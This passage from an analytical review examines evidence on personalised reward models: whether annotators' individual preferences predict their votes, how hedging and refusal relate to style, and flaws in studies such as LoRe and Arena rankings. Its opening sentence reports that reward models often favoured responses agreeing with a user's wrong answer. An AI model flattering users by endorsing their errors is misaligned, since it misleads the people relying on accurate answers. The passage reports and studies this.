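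Agreement can also be mistaken for politeness. Reward models often favoured responses that agreed with a user's wrong answer, and removing a single direction couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argues in *The Status of Style* (1975) that style can include what a writer says as well as how the writer says it. Different wordings rarely say exactly the same thing, and the choice of subject can also be distinctive. One historian may describe a period through its battles and another through its social changes, and we recognise each by that choice. On this view, constant hedging can be both a chatbot's style and part of what it asserts, so it need not be classified as only style or only values.

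Goodman's sense of style is too broad for deciding what a developer may safely personalise, because it would count political opinions as style if a chatbot expressed them regularly enough. A narrower test is whether the change alters what the response tells the user. By that test, the two sides are answering different questions. Controlled rewriting can isolate the effect of a hedge, but it can also isolate the effect of religious advice, which nobody would call a matter of style. Being able to vary a feature on its own shows that its effect can be measured, but doesn't show whether the feature is style.

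Most stance features therefore aren't style, but not all of them are values either. A hedge about the capital of Mauritania concerns evidence, and a person who dislikes it may just want an answer. Gârbacea's suggestion that a taste for hedging reflects epistemic humility is more plausible for moral questions, where the hedge expresses a view about what is open to debate. Refusing a harmful request also involves values, though the apology that comes with it is a matter of style. A single axis called "hedging" or "refusal" can combine all of these, so it is safest to report stance separately and say which kinds of prompt it comes from.

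### Counting style again

Whether stance counts as style can change the answer to the main question. Of the 23 features that Movva and colleagues could reliably describe in PRISM, two concern layout or length, five concern manner and 12 concern stance. The other four include asking a follow-up question and giving practical suggestions. In Community Alignment, two features concern layout or length, two concern manner and three concern stance, while the other 24 concern subjects, values and kinds of advice. Some of these assignments are debatable, especially between manner and stance, but moving features between those two categories wouldn't change the totals in the last column below.

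| Evidence | Style without stance | Style with stance |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, features that distinguish responses | 7 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| Community Alignment, features that distinguish responses | 4 of 31 | 7 of 31 |
| MultiPref, recorded causes of disagreement | 51% | 79% |
| HelpSteer2, recorded causes of disagreement | 67% | 72% |

The MultiPref and HelpSteer2 rows use the causes of disagreement listed by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, and treat refusals as stance. In PRISM, counting stance as style raises style's share of the features from under a third to more than four-fifths, so whether its responses differ "mostly in style" depends on how we classify hedging and neutrality. This choice matters much less in Community Alignment and HelpSteer2, because few of the features or recorded causes involve stance.

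The share of the differences between individual annotators that style explains also depends on what counts as style. In Community Alignment, layout accounted for between 17% and 42% of the variation in annotators' slopes. One of the most divisive features there is whether a response gives practical suggestions directly or turns the question into an ethical critique. Counting that feature as style too raises the range to between 21% and 52%.

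These figures are little help in judging how much people disagree over stance in general, because Community Alignment's responses rarely differ in it. PRISM's often do, but it has too few votes per person. Nahar and colleagues provide limited evidence from outside both datasets. They measured participants' need for closure, meaning their dislike of ambiguity and desire for definite answers, which seems the trait most likely to divide people over refusals. People with a greater need for closure gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. But the gap in satisfaction between individual answers and refusals was almost the same whether that need was low, average or high, at 1.96, 1.94 and 1.93 points.

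## Whether annotator-specific directions predict new choices

If an axis describes a lasting difference between people, an annotator's position on it should help predict that person's later votes. It helps only where people disagree. When two responses differ by one unit of length, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each pick the longer one 73% of the time, so a model of the average annotator already fits all four. When the responses differ by one unit of political leaning, the average weight is zero and the same model does no better than chance. A model with each person's own weight would be right 73% of the time.

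Researchers measure this benefit by held-out accuracy, the share of votes kept out of fitting that a model predicts correctly. Accuracy on the fitted votes would be misleading, because chance produces patterns that look like personal taste. Suppose 1,000 annotators each cast 15 votes, and all have the same 60% chance of choosing the longer response. About 210 of them will still pick the shorter response in most of their votes. A model that treats those votes as a real preference for short responses will fit the existing votes better, but it will predict only 56% of new votes correctly. Predicting the longer response for everybody would be right 60% of the time. With 225 votes each, only about one annotator in 1,000 would pick the shorter response in most of their votes.

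### How often people repeat their own choices

Even a perfect model of an annotator's tastes would mispredict some of their votes, because people don't always choose consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw pairs of responses and chose the one they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

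| First answer | Comparisons | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 58.6% |
| **All** | **75** | **68.0%** |

The slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers left them out when they tested their models.

With a repeat rate of 68%, even a perfect model could predict only between 68% and 80% of votes, depending on how people's uncertainty is spread across pairs. If an annotator picks response A with probability p each time, two votes agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If people lean equally strongly on every pair, they must pick their favored response with probability 0.8 to give a repeat rate of 68%, and a perfect model would predict 80% of votes. If they are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the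 rest, the repeat rate is again 68%, but a perfect model would predict only 68% of votes.

With ten people and 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Some participants may also have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the room for personalisation as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and individuals' consistency. In Community Alignment, a shared direction predicts about 67% of votes. If its annotators are as consistent as these ten, personal directions could add from 1 to 13 percentage points.

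### The null result for Reward Basis Decomposition

Reward Basis Decomposition separates the shared direction from each person's departure from it, so it allows a direct test of whether those departures predict new choices. Eldagla and colleagues drew 200 annotators, with a median of 225 response pairs each, from those with at least 50 pairs in the English conversations of Community Alignment. They reserved 20% of the conversation turns for tuning and another 20% for the final test.

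| Model | Accuracy on votes used for fitting | Accuracy on new votes |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | – | 64% |
| LoRe | 99.5% | 61% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 72.5% | 67% |

Reward Basis Decomposition beat the original reward model by 3.0 ± 0.4 percentage points, while LoRe did 3.2 ± 0.5 points worse than the original. LoRe had memorised nearly all the votes it trained on, and most of what it learned about individuals did not help predict their next choices.

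The entire 3-point gain came from the shared direction. Individual annotators' departures from it changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. An annotator's own direction predicted their votes no better than that of another annotator picked at random. The ± figures describe variation between repeated runs, so they don't fully reflect the uncertainty from studying only 200 people.

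Eldagla and colleagues tested two possible reasons why the departures didn't help. The penalty on departures might have been too heavy, but they tried nine settings, including no penalty, and the departures never helped. Annotators might also have voted on too few pairs, but the result was the same for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.

They also tested the model on new annotators. They fitted the shared direction to 140 people, froze it, and then used a few pairs from each of the other 60 to learn how that person's direction differed from the shared one.

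| Pairs from each new annotator | Shared direction only | With a personal departure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The drops are about as large as the variation between the three runs, so they may be due to chance, but adaptation never helped. The shared direction did better for the newcomers than the original reward model, which scored 63.8%.

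The shared direction worked for new people but not for a new dataset. In a separate comparison on Community Alignment's votes, a direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8%, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model and 70.5% for a direction fitted to Community Alignment itself. "Shared" therefore means shared by annotators of the same dataset when they judge the kinds of response it contains.

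The null result is a problem for systems that rely on personal weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury of low-rank reward models, each fitted to one annotator, that votes on which answer a chatbot should give. In tests with simulated annotators who held different moral views, the make-up of the jury could change the outcome. A jury fitted to Community Alignment with Reward Basis Decomposition would vote almost unanimously, because its members' directions barely differ.

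### Could the method have missed real tastes?

A null result can mean that people don't differ or that the method can't detect how they differ. Eldagla and colleagues therefore planted preferences in two datasets to see whether the method could recover them.

The first set came from the 60 simulated users in the comparison with LoRe. For 37% of the pairs, at least two users had opposite preferences.

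| Direction used to predict a simulated user's votes | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 48% |
| One direction fitted to everybody | 52% |
| The user's own fitted direction | 91% |
| The user's true direction | 100% |

The second set used the embeddings of PRISM's real response pairs, but removed any existing preference along one direction and planted a new one, so that half the annotators wanted more of whatever the direction measured and half wanted less. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy was 54% without a planted preference and 83% with one. In another comparison on the same data, personal directions scored 88% and a single shared direction scored 57%.

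The method can find personal preferences, but both tests were much easier than the real task. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, while real annotators may make the same choice only about two-thirds of the time when they see a pair again. The researchers also dropped any pair that a user was nearly indifferent about.

The preference planted in PRISM was also very prominent, at half the typical length of the difference between two embeddings. If that difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would carry only 1/64 of its length, so the planted signal would be about 30 times as large as the difference along an ordinary direction. Real differences are spread less evenly, but a taste for sustainability or religious advice is unlikely to stand out so much.

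Eldagla and colleagues accept that their tests don't rule out weaker preferences or preferences that the embeddings represent differently. All their embeddings came from one reward model, trained to give each response a single score for everyone. Such a model might discard details that matter only to some people. PRISM has about a tenth as much data per person as their Community Alignment sample, so its null result is weaker evidence. Even with simulated users, the method matched only about half to their own true direction rather than another user's.

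### The formatting error in LoRe

LoRe once seemed to provide strong evidence that personal weights predict votes. Bose and colleagues reported the following accuracy on PRISM.

| Model | Annotators used for fitting | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| One reward model for everybody | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

A gain of 10 points for new annotators would be remarkable, because LoRe had fewer than four examples from each of them on average.

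Eldagla and colleagues found that a formatting error in the released code put extra brackets around every rejected response, which probably explains the high accuracy. Testing on held-out votes did not avoid the problem, because the held-out responses had the same brackets. With the error corrected, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model.

Eldagla and colleagues say that LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected the published results. It is still unclear why the published figure was 71% when the released code gives about 98%. The code had a second error. It was meant to keep LoRe's columns close to the original reward model's scoring weights, but it loaded numbers from a different part of the network.

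LoRe's other test on real people used Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which workers choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Bose and colleagues fitted the columns to the votes of 20 workers, then estimated weights for 20 other workers from 50 votes each.

| Votes from each of the first 20 workers | One reward model for everybody | LoRe | LoRe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0% | 65.6% | 5.6 points |
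| 150 | 63.7% | 66.5% | 2.8 points |

LoRe's lead halved when the shared model had more data, so some of the lead probably arose because the shared model was undertrained. LoRe also differs from the shared model in two ways, since it learns different columns as well as personal weights. Bose and colleagues could separate the two effects by giving every worker the same average weights and measuring how much accuracy falls. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the equivalent test on Community Alignment, accuracy didn't fall at all.

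### Personalising only lists and paragraphs

Movva and colleagues did find a personal effect in Community Alignment when they adapted a model to each annotator on only the most divisive feature, whether a response uses paragraphs or a list. They first fitted the model with all the features to annotators who had cast relatively few votes. Then, for each of the more active annotators, they used one to 16 conversations to adjust the weight on this feature, kept the other weights fixed and predicted the person's remaining votes.

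The adjustment raised AUC most at 16 conversations, by 1.1%. With few conversations, it helped more if the researchers picked examples that differed strongly in layout. The gain is statistically significant but small, partly because of the spread of slopes. Responses differ on this feature in only 16% of pairs. Most people prefer lists, so knowing an individual's taste reverses the prediction only for the minority who prefer paragraphs. If the responses are otherwise evenly matched and slopes follow a bell curve, knowing everyone's taste perfectly would raise accuracy by about 5 percentage points in pairs that differ on this feature and 0.8 points overall.

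#### Why a single feature might work better

Reward Basis Decomposition should also be able to use differences over layout, so the two results seem to conflict. One explanation is that Movva and colleagues had to learn only one number about each person, while Reward Basis Decomposition usually estimated eight and had to discover which directions mattered at the same time.

They also started from the assumption that each person is probably close to average, and relied on the person's own votes only as far as the known spread justified. Roughly, the personal adjustment keeps this fraction of what the votes suggest:

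τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the slope spread and s is the typical error in a slope estimated from the person's own votes. If s is 0.4, the fraction is 52% for paragraphs, 23% for sustainability and 3% for food. A few votes are therefore enough to personalise layout but give almost no information about how much an annotator cares whether a response mentions food. Reward Basis Decomposition applies the same penalty to departures in every direction, so it can't give the votes more weight for layout than for food.

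The measures also differ. Accuracy improves only if a personal weight changes which response the model predicts will win. AUC can also improve when the model learns that one person strongly prefers lists and another only slightly, even if it predicts that both will choose the list. Movva and colleagues also used general-purpose text embeddings, which may preserve more information about layout than a reward model's internal representations do.

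Predictions may also improve because active annotators differ as a group from the less active ones who supplied the starting weights. For example, if active annotators like lists more on average, adjusting each person's weight would improve predictions even if they all had the same taste. Refitting the starting model to active annotators would test this. A group difference is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because active annotators' slopes vary far more for paragraphs than for any other feature.

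The most plausible reading is that personal tastes in layout are real but add little to prediction, and that Reward Basis Decomposition is too coarse to detect them. Running both methods on the same annotators with the same measure would settle this. We can't learn much about values from either result, because Movva and colleagues deliberately personalised a harmless feature and didn't report the same test for sustainability or religion.

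### Volunteers and personalised answers

PReF has the most impressive result with real users. Shenfeld and colleagues showed 28 volunteers 30 prompts each, with two answers per prompt. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the volunteer's tastes. In the last 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was adapted to the volunteer, who didn't know the purpose had changed. Volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

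This measures something different from held-out accuracy on existing votes. GPT-4o rewrote its default answer in many ways, using random combinations of traits such as formal, humorous or concise, and PReF chose the version that best matched the volunteer's weights as the adapted answer. The default and adapted answers could differ a great deal in the traits that PReF had measured. Community Alignment's responses have a fairly consistent style, so even people with strong tastes in tone would have few chances to show them.

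The 67% also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from personalization. If nearly everyone prefers engaging answers to GPT-4o's default, PReF could win by making all its answers more engaging. Selecting the best of many rewrites might also improve an answer for reasons unrelated to the user. A better comparison would give each volunteer one answer chosen with their own weights and another chosen with the average weights or a stranger's.

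Some volunteers almost always chose the adapted answer, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the small set of traits may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, so a broader group might respond differently.

PReF also did well with simulated users on PRISM, where its adapted answers won 77% of comparisons after five votes from each user and 80% after ten. A language model cast those votes, based on PRISM participants' profiles. This doesn't contradict the null result from PRISM's human votes, because a simulated participant can follow a written profile much more faithfully than a person follows their own stated values.

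### Why simulated users are easier to predict

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on two datasets with simulated users, P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, and one with human votes, Reddit TL;DR. The simulated users in P-SOUPS have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and those in Personal-LLM are eight different reward models. The human votes come from the five most prolific workers in Reddit TL;DR.

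| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users opposed the majority |
|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 16% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 49% | 27% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS and also worked well on Personal-LLM. On Reddit TL;DR, a single shared reward model did about as well as the personalised ones. The only clear exception, a method that showed a language model examples of the user's past votes, scored close to chance.

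Lack of data probably doesn't explain the human result. Bose and colleagues report that the 40 most active TL;DR workers averaged about 4,000 pairs each, and these five were the most active. Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to low disagreement, but TL;DR has more disagreement than Personal-LLM by the stricter measure in the last column. The small gain could instead come from workers being inconsistent. A simulated user always gives the same answer to the same question, so every disagreement between two simulated users is predictable. Some disagreements among TL;DR's workers may arise only because a worker would choose differently on another day, but this can't be checked because no worker was asked the same question twice.

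Dong and colleagues adapted an existing reward model to individual simulated users in P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM. This benefited those users, but the model's performance on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. That performance hardly changed when the model was adapted on TL;DR, where there was less to learn about each person.

Newer work also finds human judgements of personalised answers hard to predict. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that several small reward models trained on people's ratings of such answers gave scores with a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings, similar to much larger language models acting as judges. These reward models predict a general rating, not one person's, so the result doesn't test annotator-specific directions. Trained annotators agreed only moderately, and the paper suggests that models fitted to individual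 users may be necessary.

### Personal rankings on Arena

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) report evidence in *Personalized Benchmarking* that seems to point the other way. They ranked the chatbots separately for each of the 115 users in an Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each ranking with the overall one using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

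| Method of ranking | Average correlation with the overall ranking | Range across users |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.04 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Elo | 0.43 | −0.32 to 0.90 |

The Elo system starts every chatbot with the same rating and adjusts the ratings of the two chatbots compared in each vote. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking does not reflect most users' preferences and is "actively misleading" as a guide to choosing a model.

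The data are too sparse to support this. The users averaged 59 queries, but 20 chatbots can form 190 pairs. If each query produced one vote, a typical user never saw most pairs and saw each chatbot about six times. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

Suppose all 115 users had identical tastes and the chatbots' true win rates had a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance errors of 20 points would then reduce the correlation between a user's ranking and the true one to about 0.44, or to about 0.30 for a user with only 25 votes. The observed Elo figure of 0.43 is therefore about what we would expect even if nobody disagreed. If the true standard deviation were 15 points, the expected correlation would be 0.59, which would leave some room for personal differences.

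The Bradley–Terry correlation is lower than the Elo correlation of 0.43, but it isn't better evidence of disagreement, because both come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences and that Elo smooths them toward the overall ranking. But each user's Elo ratings depend only on that user's votes, so other people's votes can't move them closer to the overall ranking. The 0.43 correlation must therefore come from agreement in the user's own votes.

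A more likely explanation is that the Bradley–Terry fit is unreliable with so few votes. A user with 25 votes sees each chatbot two or three times, so a chatbot will often win or lose all its battles. Its best-fitting score is then plus or minus infinity, and the resulting order can depend on how the software handles infinite scores.

Gârbacea and colleagues' confidence intervals and significance tests mainly address whether the average correlation differs from zero. To find out whether users have stable tastes of their own, researchers could split each user's votes in half and rank the chatbots from each half. If they do, a user's two rankings would agree with each other more than with rankings from the same number of other people's votes. Researchers could also simulate users who all share the overall ranking, give them the same battles and see how low the correlations fall.

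The paper also describes neural networks that predict a user's ranking of chatbots from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. Their error was lower than the error from giving everyone the average ranking, by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. But the networks had 778 inputs and only 97 users to learn from, and the researchers chose the networks' settings using the same 18 users on whom they measured the error. The result is therefore weak evidence that the networks would work for other users. Even if they did, the reason might not be taste. Users who mostly ask for code may rank a chatbot higher than users who mostly ask about history do, because it is better at code.
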